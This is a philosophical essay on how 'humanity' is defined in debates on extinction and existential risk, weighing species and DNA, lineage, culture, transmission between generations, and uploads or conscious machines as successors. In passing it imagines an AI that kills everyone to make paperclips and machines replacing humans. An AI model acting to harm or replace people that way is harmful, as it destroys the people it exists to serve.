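# What makes humanity worth preserving: DNA, way of life, emotions and other definitions

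## What "humanity" means in talk of extinction and existential risk

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity. Philosophers largely neglected its ethics until recently, and those who now write about it mostly ask how to prevent it, or whether it would be bad and why. The answers depend on what would count as humanity surviving. For example, a catastrophe might leave only a few families in a valley, a population that can no longer speak, or computers running copies of human minds.

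Common definitions of humanity include the biological species *Homo sapiens* and its DNA, a human way of life, and the emotional character of human beings. Other definitions rest on abilities such as reasoning and making art, which non-humans might also have, and some combine several of these features. The choice of definition affects how we judge the replacement of humans by conscious machines, which would be a complete loss if humanity is a species but might be humanity carrying on in a new form if it is a set of abilities.

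### Senses of the word

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with the Cambridge English Dictionary, which defines humanity as all living human beings taken together. On this definition, extinction is easy to recognise, because humanity ends when the last human dies, just as the dodo ended with the last dodo. Strictly, a human is any member of the genus *Homo*, but *Homo erectus* and our other close relatives died out long ago, so in practice the word refers to *Homo sapiens*.

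The dictionary sense of "humanity" conflates the people alive today with the human species. Practically all the people alive today will be dead in a little over a century, even if we prevent asteroid impacts and pandemics. Their deaths would not count as extinction, because the species is a line of descent that continues as new members replace the old.

Many writers use "humanity" to mean a collective that is more than the species and outlasts its members, as a university outlasts its students. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Frick imagines human beings who live in separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that an earlier one existed. He says that the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential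 risk, Toby Ord writes that cooperation allowed humans to "form something greater than ourselves", and he speaks of "our" future and "our" potential. Finneron-Burns, who was forty when she wrote her article, replies that her own future probably consists of about forty-three more years, without a great discovery. Ord's "our" can therefore hardly refer to the prospects of individual people.

She compares this collective to a forest. We can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, because the Sphinx lasts. A forest lasts only if new trees replace the dead ones, so anyone who wants to keep it must want some new trees, though not more forests.

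The comparison exposes a slip in Frick's argument. A critic might say that if the reason to avoid extinction is to have more happy people, then many trillions living at once would be as good as the same number spread over a far longer time. Frick answers that we can respect a thing's final value without wanting more instances of it. But there is only one humanity, so the answer makes sense only if it concerns individual humans. On that reading, it permits extinction, since respecting the humans who exist would not commit us to creating others. Frick told Finneron-Burns that he did not intend this. The forest analogy repairs the argument but leaves the definition of humanity vague, because no exact number of people makes humanity, just as no exact number of trees makes a forest.

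Moral philosophers also use the word in Immanuel Kant's sense, to mean a person's rational nature, roughly the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. Douglas MacLean's *Rethinking the Value of Humanity* (2025), a review of an essay collection with the same title, summarises Kant's position that we must treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means, because such beings have a dignity beyond any price and deserve respect as well as the concern we might give to a pet. Humanity in this sense is a property of individuals rather than a group, so it would still exist if only one rational being were left alive, and a rational being of another species would have it too.

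MacLean notes that the different senses raise different problems. If "humanity" means the species, we have to ask what we owe to future generations. If it means the moral worth of individuals, we have to explain why newborns and people with severe dementia have that worth, even though they lack the properties philosophers usually think confer it. An argument about one sense does not carry over to the other, so a proof that every human being has dignity would not show that there must always be human beings.

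### Definitions of existential risk

Much of the debate about extinction is now framed in terms of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for desirable development. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

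Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. In his view, it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, and permanently preventing any such change might be a catastrophe itself.

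He does not always use the broad sense. When he discusses what might follow a disaster, he considers a new intelligent species that evolves to fill the place of "an extinct humanity". That species would also be intelligent life from Earth, so under his definition it is unclear whether humanity has ended or has returned after a gap.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves treats his definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent, because Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase and extends it to any new kinds of moral agent we might give rise to.

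Greaves refines the simple definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, into the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She includes "premature" because the species will end eventually in any case, if only with the heat death of the universe. She refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than the human species because our descendants might evolve into another species, or beings we create might replace us. From an impartial point of view, neither need be a catastrophe as long as the successors are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences). She uses "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because people who moved to other planets and lived well there would not have suffered a catastrophe. She judges even this definition too narrow, since a permanent world dictatorship, or a nuclear war that left a small population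 permanently at subsistence level, could be about as bad without causing extinction.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2015) gives one counterexample to the species definition and another to the broad definition. In the first, we evolve over millions of years into *Gedanken experimentus*, a species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. If existential catastrophe means the end of *Homo sapiens*, this improvement would count as one. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

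The Problem of Bad Extinction is the opposite case. Someone transfers the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it copies itself many times. The copies make themselves vastly more intelligent, kill every human being, settle the cosmos and live happily. On the broad definition, the killing of all humans is not an existential catastrophe here, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by some standards, fulfilled its potential.

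Torres tentatively proposes to define the group at risk as our current population or any future population that we care about. This definition gives the expected result for both stories, but it makes whether a catastrophe has happened depend on whom the speaker cares about. Two people who care about different populations could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree on whether it contained a catastrophe.

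"Potential" causes trouble as well. Torres points out that a transhumanist, who wants to use technology to move beyond present human nature, and an anarcho-primitivist, who wants a return to hunting and gathering, will measure it in opposite ways. Greaves asks what sort of quantity it could be, whatever one's values. Suppose it is the value of the best future that remains possible. Then a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow destroys no potential at all, because the best future is still possible. Suppose instead that it is how well things can be expected to go if humanity follows the best course open to it. Then the definition leaves out catastrophes that consist in humanity's failing to do so, such as a locked-in dictatorship. She concludes that potential has to mean expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Leaving aside her refinements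 about which probabilities to use, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

Here V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) is its expected value if C happens, and V(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct instantly and painlessly. α is a large fraction; Greaves suggests that either 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable.

V(X) still depends on what "humanity" means, and this can change the result. Suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand, 60 if conscious machines replace us, and 0 if nobody is left, and that α is 90 per cent. If X is the end of *Homo sapiens* with the machines carrying on, extinction is a loss of 40 and the threshold is 36, so replacement by machines, also a loss of 40, is an existential catastrophe. If X is the end of all intelligent life from Earth, extinction is a loss of 100 and the threshold is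 90, so the same replacement falls far short of it. Greaves's remarks on successor species suggest the wider reading, but the formula alone does not specify which one to use.

### Kinds of extinction

One way to reduce the confusion is to use separate terms for different kinds of extinction. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes terminal from final extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns. Final extinction also requires that we leave no successors to take our place. An asteroid that killed all life on Earth would cause both. If genetically engineered descendants outlived the last members of *Homo sapiens*, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

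Normative extinction occurs when we have successors but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's main example is a population of intelligent machines that could run laboratories and write poems but would not be conscious. Another example is an artificial intelligence that kills everyone to make paperclips. That would be terminal extinction for us but not final extinction, since the machine would succeed us. It would also be normative extinction for anyone who thinks a future of paperclips has no value.

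Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction. Rubén Mantella, reporting on Torres's book *Human Extinction* in *La dictadura del futuro* (2026), describes another of these, phyletic extinction, as the end of a particular species, in contrast to the loss of properties we consider important. The purest case is gradual and happens through what biologists call anagenesis, in which a whole lineage changes until its members belong to a new species. *Gedanken experimentus* comes about in this way. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, though nobody need have died early and no one could identify the year it happened.

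Mantella suspects that most people in the West would give up membership of the species without much regret if they could keep their capacity to feel, think, speak and judge. He also mentions the reverse case, the film *Planet of the Apes* (1968), in which *Homo sapiens* survives but "humanity" is lost. He counts this as normative extinction, which stretches the term beyond Torres's 2023 definition, because the people in the film are still members of our species, not its successors.

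The names matter because people can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority in a one-sentence statement, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Torres, a severe critic of transhumanism, argues that some notable signatories want to avoid final and normative extinction but would accept terminal extinction if the right successors followed. The statement is weak evidence of what any particular signatory meant. Still, the word "extinction" is ambiguous, because on Bostrom's definition *Homo sapiens* can disappear forever without humanity going extinct.

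### What makes it humanity and what makes it worth preserving

Finneron-Burns traces part of the disagreement to the habit of including the reasons for valuing humanity in its definition. She distinguishes constitutive features, without which something would no longer be humanity, from value-giving features, which make humanity worth preserving whether or not they are part of what humanity is. Similarly, a knife must have a blade to be a knife, but it doesn't have to be sharp, even though sharpness makes it worth keeping.

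Frick writes that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", but Finneron-Burns finds it unclear whether he treats flourishing as part of what humanity is or as what gives humanity its value. Suppose that every human life became wretched and stayed that way. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, humanity has ended and only unhappy human bodies remain, so an opponent of extinction would need a reason to keep creating them. If flourishing gives humanity its value, humanity still exists but has lost its worth, so the opponent would need a reason other than flourishing to preserve it. She argues that in either case Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in such a world. Someone who thinks that the species has a value of its own, independent of how well its members live, could still disagree.

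If the misery lifts after three hundred years and people begin to live well again, the constitutive reading implies that humanity died, stayed dead for three centuries and came back, although parents were raising children the whole time. On the value-giving reading, the same humanity went through a terrible period and recovered. The second description is far more natural, which is a reason to doubt that flourishing belongs in the definition of humanity, however much it matters.

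Bostrom and Greaves disagree in a similar way about consciousness. Bostrom considers a future in which unconscious machines replace biological minds. He classes it not as extinction but as a "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the height of its technology but almost nothing of value comes of it. In his scheme, consciousness gives humanity value but is not part of what makes it humanity. Greaves's extinction-based definition requires sentient life, so under it the same event is an extinction, though the two would probably agree on how bad the outcome was.

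### Two tests and four cases

Imagined cases can help establish whether a feature is sufficient or necessary for humanity. The isolation test keeps the feature and removes everything else. If humanity still seems to be there, the feature is sufficient. The removal test takes away only that feature, and if humanity then seems to be gone, the feature is necessary.

A planet of contented dolphins and no people would have flourishing but not humanity, so flourishing is not sufficient for humanity, though it might still be necessary. A feature fails the removal test when humanity seems to survive its loss. Such a feature does not belong in the definition, but it may still be most of what makes humanity worth saving. Each case therefore calls for separate judgements about whether what remains is humanity and whether it is worth preserving.

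Human features are also hard to imagine away one at a time. Someone who imagines human beings without reason usually imagines them without science, law and most art too, and may be reacting strongly to any of these losses.

Finneron-Burns describes four cases and holds that humanity has ended in all of them, because she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The cases are still useful to people who reject that definition.

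In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves only a few people, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species has not died out, and a classical total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being in all lives, would count a few happy survivors as better than none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would wonder what the point was. She also notes that Bostrom counts a small population in permanent misery as an existential catastrophe.

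However, the case mixes small numbers with impending extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives estimates of the minimum viable population that range from 150 to 40,000 people. Below the minimum, a species has too little genetic diversity to persist, so a single couple is already on the way to extinction. A better test of whether small numbers matter in themselves would be a population that stays at 50,000 forever.

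In *The Stupid Virus*, an infection spreads over the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason, so that they can no longer use complex language, make art or music, or discover anything. They remain *Homo sapiens* by any biological standard. The case is a removal test for reason and comes close to an isolation test for the species. Finneron-Burns mentions variants in which people lose their intelligence through dependence on technology, or evolution favours large numbers of unintelligent descendants. She also includes a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, but this is a different kind of loss because the survivors can still think, argue and tell stories. Someone could easily say that humanity had ended with the virus but survived the collapse.

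*Hell on Earth* is the world in which everyone is miserable, whether because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Flourishing is lost, but the species survives and, in some versions, so do reason and culture. The cause affects how well the test isolates the loss of flourishing. A regime that forbids science and art removes culture too, while people in a ruined climate might be wretched and still sing, pray and do mathematics.

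In the remaining case, *Homo sapiens* disappears but nearly everything else remains. In one version, people become uploads. A computer reproduces the processes of each person's brain, and if the transfer succeeds, the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness survive. In the other version, artificial intelligence becomes conscious and takes our place. Either population could reason, make discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions. They might also live longer than we do, with less work and no disease or physical pain. Finneron-Burns treats the two versions together, although an upload would remember a human childhood and a conscious machine might have no human past. Someone who thinks of humanity as a collective defined by its links to earlier generations, as Frick's example suggests, could accept the uploads as humanity but not the machines.

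## The biological answer: the human species and its DNA

One familiar answer is that humanity is *Homo sapiens*, so preserving humanity means keeping the species going. People often express this in terms of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information in our cells. "Preserving human DNA" can mean preserving a genetic sequence, which is information and could be stored on a disc or in a book as well as in a cell. It can also mean preserving a lineage, in which living organisms reproduce and pass DNA to their young.

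Sequence and lineage normally go together, but one is possible without the other. If evolution on a distant planet happened to produce creatures who matched us gene for gene but shared no ancestor with us, they would be human if humanity is defined by sequence, but not if it is defined by lineage. Our remote descendants might still belong to the lineage even if mutations had changed much of the sequence.

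Official usage mixes the two. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) quotes the explanatory notes to a UNESCO declaration on the genome. The notes apply "human genome" to each individual's genes and to the entire range of genes in the human race, and they include both the DNA molecules and the information in them. Kabata and Thaldar object that a definition this broad is meaningless. It also doesn't help us think about extinction, because the molecules, the information and the people who carry them could disappear at different times.

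### What a species is

The lineage claim requires a way to decide which organisms belong to the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species", all prominent in the scientific literature. The three approaches most relevant here differ on when a species ends.

Under the interbreeding concept, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another and have fertile young. The concept applies to populations rather than individuals, so a person who cannot have children is still a member. The species ends when no such group is left. The concept works well for animals alive at the same time, but populations that lived a million years apart never had the chance to breed with each other, so biologists have to guess whether they could have.

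Under the lineage concept, an organism belongs to a species by descent. The philosopher David Hull gave the idea its classic defence in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). He argued that a species is a historical individual with a place in space and time, rather than a class like copper. An atom can be copper anywhere in the universe without any connection to other copper atoms, whereas Hull thought that organisms belong to their species as connected parts belong to an animal. His reason was that natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it to their offspring, so the generations of an evolving species must form an unbroken chain. A species in this sense ends when its last member dies or when the lineage gives way to new ones. It can't return afterwards, and later organisms that merely resembled its members would not bring it back.

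The philosopher Richard Boyd's cluster concept defines a species by many traits that its members tend to share, none of them essential. Members stay alike because of interbreeding, common patterns of development and common environments. Dogs tend to have four legs, for example, but a three-legged dog is still a dog. On this view, a species ends when no organisms share enough of these traits, and it could in principle return if similar organisms appeared later.

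The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems for the cluster concept. Many differences within a species, such as those between males and females or between a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes, are as stable as the similarities. And biologists usually cite common descent to explain why organisms with different traits, living under different conditions, belong to one species. The lineage concept is therefore the best basis for the biological answer, although the other two concepts remain in use.

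None of the three treats a species as having an essence, a feature shared by all its members and nothing else. Philosophers since Aristotle had often assumed species were like gold, whose atomic structure explains its melting point. Evolution makes this unlikely. An essential trait would have to occur in every member for as long as the species lasted, despite mutation, and in no other species in the history of life. This also counts against the sequence claim, since a stretch of DNA would have to meet the same conditions to distinguish humans from other species.

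Common ancestry can determine who is human, but it doesn't explain why humans typically talk, reason and make music. Philosophers usually cite these traits when they explain why our extinction would be a loss. The philosopher Michael Devitt argues that a theory of species should explain why zebras have stripes as well as why a particular animal is a zebra.

### The case for the biological answer

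The biological answer is clear and needs no special rule for humans. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main international list of threatened species, counts a species as extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", as quoted in the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*. The glossary entry *extinction* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, also defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died.

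The definition can still be difficult to apply. Current Conservation's *Understanding how experts classify species as extinct* explains that "Extinct" is the only category on the list without a quantitative framework. The last confirmed sighting of the slender-billed curlew, a wading bird, was in Morocco in 1995, but it was not listed as extinct until October 2025, according to *Slender-billed curlew*. People were unsure whether any birds were left, but they could all agree on what extinction would mean. Likewise, two people with opposite views about what makes life worth living could agree on whether any humans were still alive, but they might never agree on whether humanity's "potential" had survived.

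Another advantage of the biological answer is that it includes every human being. On the lineage concept, membership of *Homo sapiens* is necessary and sufficient for being human, so an organism born without reason or any capacity for social life can still belong. Newborns and people with severe dementia are therefore full members. Definitions based on ability need a special clause to include them, and definitions based on culture risk treating some peoples as better examples of humanity than others.

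Membership of a single species has been an important idea in the history of human rights. Daniel Lev of Human Rights Watch/Asia argued in 1993 that it is the simplest thing people have in common, and that their differences quickly lose significance beside it. He added that we can all feel pain, hunger and deprivation in the same ways. Much of the argument depends on this second point. If a stranger's suffering matters because it hurts, then the same suffering would also matter in a creature outside the species, and shared ancestry is mainly a reliable sign of who can suffer as we do.

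### The genome in international law

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) is the best-known official statement connecting humanity with its DNA. Under Article 1, the genome is the basis for the "fundamental unity" of human beings and for recognising their dignity and diversity. The article ends: "In a symbolic sense, it is the heritage of humanity."

Neither sentence equates humanity with its genome. A heritage belongs to someone, so the wording implies that the genome is something humanity has. Article 2 warns against reducing individuals to their genetic characteristics, and Article 3 describes the genome as something that "by its nature evolves". The text therefore gives little support for preserving one fixed DNA sequence forever.

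The word "symbolic" was a political compromise. Early drafts called the genome the common heritage of mankind, a legal term for resources such as the deep seabed that no state or company may appropriate. Kabata and Thaldar report that government experts disagreed about the term's implications. Developing countries feared it would let international companies appropriate the genome, while developed countries disliked its communal side and preferred to protect the genome at the level of the individual. The drafters were therefore arguing mostly about ownership and access to research, although "safeguarding the integrity of the human species" also appears in their records as an aim.

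UNESCO's General Conference adopted the declaration unanimously on 11 November 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 9 December 1998, as *Criminalizing genomic discrimination* records. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and it does not prohibit germ-line interventions, which change the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. Under Article 24, UNESCO's bioethics committee should advise on practices that "could be contrary to human dignity", such as germ-line interventions. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty from 1997, does prohibit germ-line modification and binds the countries that have ratified it, as *Is selecting better than modifying* notes.

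In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the American health lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a worldwide ban through a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. States that joined would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cells intentionally altered in an inheritable way. The lawyers wrote that these techniques "can alter the essence of humanity itself", and that no scientist or company has the right to decide on their use for everyone else.

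Annas and colleagues argue that cloning could lead to genocide. People who can clone will try to modify the cloned cells to get "better" children. If they succeed, a new species or subspecies will emerge. Its members will probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans may attack first to protect themselves. Annas and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments of this kind are potential weapons of mass destruction.

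This conclusion does not depend on any view about the essence of humanity. If creating a second group would lead to a war of extermination, that is reason enough not to create it. The prediction is the weak point, because the modified people would have to be numerous and distinct enough to form a separate group, and hostile enough to attack. Here Annas and colleagues rely on scenarios by the biologist Lee Silver and the novelist Nancy Kress. Past genocides took place within a single species, which shows that small differences can be enough for mass killing, but also that belonging to one species is little protection against it. Annas and colleagues also argue, less speculatively, that the danger to the children is enough by itself to justify the treaty, though this argument would no longer apply if the techniques became safe.

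Their claim about essence is harder to defend. They say that cloning would change a fundamental characteristic of being human by making sexual reproduction optional. Yet they accept that cloning might save humans from extinction if a catastrophe left everyone sterile. If a population of clones would count as humanity saved, sexual reproduction cannot be essential to humanity. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, whom they quote and disagree with, points out that a clone's chromosomes come from a mother and a father like anyone else's, but by way of an earlier child of the same parents. Under the lineage concept, a clone is an ordinary member of the species.

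A child with one altered gene and two human parents still belongs to the human lineage. The proposed treaty would ban creating such a child even if the alteration only corrected a harmful mutation, yet it would allow chance mutations to pass to the next generation. The treaty therefore protects inheritance that nobody has planned, which may be worth protecting but is different from the human DNA sequence or the human lineage.

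### A genome without people

In 2024 a team led by Peter Kazansky, a specialist in optoelectronics, made an object that can be used to test the sequence claim. The University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) describes how the team used very fast lasers to write the full human genome into a small transparent disc. The material is equivalent to fused quartz and can withstand temperatures of up to 1000 °C, and the university expects the data to last for billions of years. To ensure accuracy, the researchers had each of the genome's roughly three billion letters sequenced 150 times. The disc is now kept in an archive in a salt cave at Hallstatt, Austria.

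Because the finder might be another species or a machine, the team engraved a key that does not rely on words or numbers. It shows the chemical elements in DNA, the four bases, the double helix, and how genes fit into a chromosome that the finder could insert into a cell.

If everyone died tomorrow and the disc survived in its cave in Austria, the sequence claim would imply that humanity had survived too. This is very hard to believe, because the disc is not alive and has no experiences, and no human would exist anywhere. The university itself writes of a blueprint to bring humanity "back from extinction", which makes sense only if humanity would be extinct in the meantime. Kazansky and his colleagues also plan to store the genome of the woolly mammoth so that they can revive it, which would be unnecessary if having the sequence were enough for the species to survive.

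Even if we claim only that the disc preserves humanity's potential, most of what is needed to realise that potential lies outside the disc. Scientists cannot currently create a human from genetic information alone. In the University of Southampton's *Preserving DNA in everlasting memory crystals*, Kazansky says that the finder would have to use the data in "a living but emptied donor cell". After our extinction, both that cell and a substitute for a womb would have to come from another species or a laboratory. The infants would then need someone to feed them and teach them to speak.

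If all this succeeded, and machines found the disc after a million years and grew a healthy population from it, it is less clear whether the new people would belong to our species. They would count as *Homo sapiens* on the cluster concept, because they would be sufficiently like us, and probably on the interbreeding concept, because they could have had children with people alive today. Hull's view suggests that they would not count, because for a million years there would have been no organisms to continue the lineage. A defender of revival could compare the disc to a frozen embryo that someone thaws after many years, although the embryo is itself an organism and the disc is only a record of one.

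Smithsonian Magazine's *In case humans go extinct this memory crystal will store our genome* quotes an interview in which Kazansky also spoke of "information immortality" that could safeguard human identity. But identical twins begin life with practically the same genome and are still two people, so a copy of someone's genome would produce something like a twin born later, with none of that person's memories.

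### Genetic variation and Neanderthal ancestry

Defining humanity by its DNA also requires deciding whose sequence counts as the human one. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that published its first draft in 2001, found people to be 99.9 per cent genetically similar, according to Kabata and Thaldar. The remaining 0.1 per cent is about three million letters out of three billion, and counts that include inserted, missing and repeated stretches of DNA give a larger difference. Scientists assembled the project's reference sequence from several people's DNA, so probably no one has ever had that exact sequence.

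A defender of the sequence claim could answer that humanity is a range of sequences. However, the range has no fixed limits, because children are born with mutations that neither parent had. We could decide how much difference to allow, but we count a child with an unusual mutation as human because the child has human parents. The criterion is then descent, and the sequence is only evidence of it.

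Neanderthal ancestry makes the limits even less definite. Neanderthals were archaic humans who had children with members of our species before disappearing roughly 40,000 years ago. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa generally inherited about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and most people of African descent inherited much less. These percentages measure ancestry rather than genetic difference, because most of the DNA letters in the inherited stretches are the same in everyone.

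Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* interbred and had fertile descendants, so a species definition based strictly on interbreeding would put them in one species. Biologists who classify them separately usually give more weight to their long separate history and distinct anatomy. Either way, a person with no Neanderthal ancestry is as human as a person with some. If a future generation lost all Neanderthal DNA, few people would say that part of humanity had died out.

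Neanderthals are a useful test of the idea that a species survives as long as its DNA does. They are extinct, but much of their DNA still exists in small pieces scattered among billions of people. If some future species got 2 per cent of its DNA from us and no human beings were left, we would have survived only in the sense that Neanderthals have. Few people who want to prevent human extinction would be satisfied with that.

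### Small populations and the loss of reason

The sequence claim therefore fails as a definition of humanity. The lineage claim is better, but the cases of the remnant population and the virus that destroys reason show its limits.

If only a remnant survives, the lineage lasts as long as anyone does, so even a doomed couple would still be humanity for a lifetime or two. A stable population of 50,000 would also be humanity. That is plausible, because for most of prehistory the world had fewer people than Tokyo has now, and it would be odd to conclude that humanity had not yet begun.

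IPBES calls a species functionally extinct when it survives in such low numbers that it no longer has any functional importance. For a predator or a pollinating insect, that importance might lie in its effect on other species. Applying the term to human beings would require us to decide what their function is. If it is to carry on science and art, for instance, then the definition depends on a value judgement, and the biological answer loses its main advantage.

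The virus is a more serious problem for the biological answer, which implies that humanity has survived because the lineage is intact. Finneron-Burns thinks many people would reject this. She argues that without intelligence, culture and the ability to progress, humans would not really differ from any other animal species. Many people regret the loss of any species, but most probably think human extinction would be uniquely bad. She believes this is because of our unusual attributes, not because *Homo sapiens* is inherently better.

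A defender can reply that the victims are still human. A woman who loses her reason through illness remains human, and her family and doctors would be right to treat her as such. It is hard to see why the same illness should make her less human when everyone else has it too. Recovery may also be possible while the lineage lasts, if the virus dies out or some children are born immune, whereas extinction would rule it out.

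If the damage is permanent and every child inherits it, recovery is impossible. A defender of the biological answer can then best respond by accepting that humanity has survived but has lost most of what made it worth preserving. This position is consistent, because the lineage can be part of what defines humanity without being what makes it valuable. But it means that the survival of the lineage cannot be everything people hope for when they hope humanity will survive.

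### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom objects more broadly that the boundary of a species need not match the boundary of what we have reason to value, so he defines humanity without mentioning the species. His example is again descendants who have changed too much to interbreed with us but may be no worse for the change.

The example depends partly on the species concept. Descendants who could not interbreed with us would be a new species under the interbreeding concept, but an unbroken line of descent could still connect them to us, and how far a lineage can change before it counts as a different one is a separate question. The objection does not depend on the example, though, because biologists draw species boundaries to explain how living things evolve, and it would be a coincidence if those boundaries always marked a difference in value.

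Bostrom's own definition is open to a similar complaint, because "Earth-originating" is loosely a condition about ancestry. A civilisation from another planet might be just as wise and happy as our descendants, but it would not be humanity on his definition. It is not obvious why the definition should mention Earth if what we have reason to value can be found anywhere. If origin does matter, the defender of the species can ask why the relevant origin is a planet rather than a family of organisms.

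The more modest position is that the human lineage is necessary for humanity but not sufficient. Finneron-Burns holds a version of this view, in which humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this view, humanity would not survive the virus, so it avoids the worst results of the purely biological answer. It also means that a population of machines could not be humanity merely by doing what we do.

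She recognises that anyone who includes human bodies has to explain why they matter apart from what people can do with them, and she suggests that we feel a kinship with our own kind. Without an explanation, requiring a human body seems arbitrary in the case of the uploads. If everyone alive chose to become an upload and kept their memories, skills and values, humanity would, under this requirement, end when the last human body died, even though each of them might say that they were still there.

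## The cultural answer: a human way of life

The cultural answer is that humanity is a human way of life, so humanity survives as long as someone lives that way. Someone who thinks the uploads would still be humanity may be thinking of the culture they would take with them, such as languages, songs, laws, jokes and memories of the people who taught them. Culture here means whatever people learn from one another rather than inherit through their genes.

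"A human way of life" can mean particular practices and institutions, such as farming, marriage or universities. By this definition, humanity ends when those practices end. A second definition, based on transmission, lets the practices change completely as long as each generation learns from the one before and teaches the next. The broadest definition requires only a capacity for culture, the ability to invent practices and pass them on, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

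A particular way of life, the transmission of culture, and the capacity for culture normally go together, but one can end while another continues. If a farming people moves to the city and raises its children there, its particular way of life ends but transmission continues. If infants grew up with no adults or records and invented their own language, transmission would have broken but the capacity would remain.

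### Generations that start from nothing

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) describes disconnected generations, each of which dies out before the next is born. They strongly support the transmission version. The case would be biologically possible if, for example, machines thawed frozen embryos and raised the infants without telling them that anyone came before.

Each generation might be healthy, clever and happy. Its members could make up songs and perhaps work out some geometry, but they could get no further than people can in one lifetime, because nobody could read a book by someone dead or finish what a grandparent began. Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* quotes Frick, who lists among the losses "our sense of history, cultural traditions, relationships between parents and children".

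The last item on that list complicates the example, because anyone who imagines a world without parents may be reacting to the missing love rather than the missing history. Suppose instead that people live in ordinary families and parents still love their children, but every thirty years all records disappear and everyone forgets what earlier generations taught them. If this world also seems to have lost something important, then transmission between generations matters apart from family affection.

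Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's claim about what "humanity" means but omits his claim that the disconnected generations also lack much of what seems uniquely valuable about humanity. In both claims, Frick says only that "a lot" would be lost. Someone who met one of these generations would hardly say that humanity had died out. The example is better evidence that transmission makes humanity worth preserving than that humanity cannot exist without it.

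### People who live after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value now depends on other people living after we die. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to suppose that they will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He conjectures that most people would be dismayed, even though they would not live to see it, and doubts that many would try to calculate whether the end of love and creativity outweighed the end of torture and oppression.

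People would be dismayed partly for the loved ones who would die in the collision. But Scheffler thinks they would also grieve for other things they care about, including institutions, practices and ways of life. In his account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being disposed to feel emotions about it, seeing those emotions as deserved, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. Someone who values a thing in this way will nearly always want it to continue.

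The asteroid would also affect what people did while they were still alive. Scheffler thinks projects would be especially likely to lose their point if they may succeed only in the distant future, or if their value lies in benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help patients only until the collision. Much political activism and most efforts to improve institutions are vulnerable for similar reasons.

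Scheffler also uses a case in which nobody dies early, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where human beings have become infertile. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on his discussion, people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. A novel is evidence only of what readers find believable, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, was sceptical that people would lose interest in so much. He thought people could go on caring about whatever they value for its own sake. Someone who loves playing the cello might well keep playing. Scheffler's argument is therefore much stronger for cancer research than for music or friendship.

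Combining his argument with Frick's example shows that the vulnerable projects need not only people who come later but also something that reaches them from us, as the transmission version requires. Suppose that after the infertile generation dies, a new population appears that knows nothing about us and finds nothing we left behind. Cancer researchers would have no more reason to continue than if nobody came later, because none of the new patients could benefit from their results.

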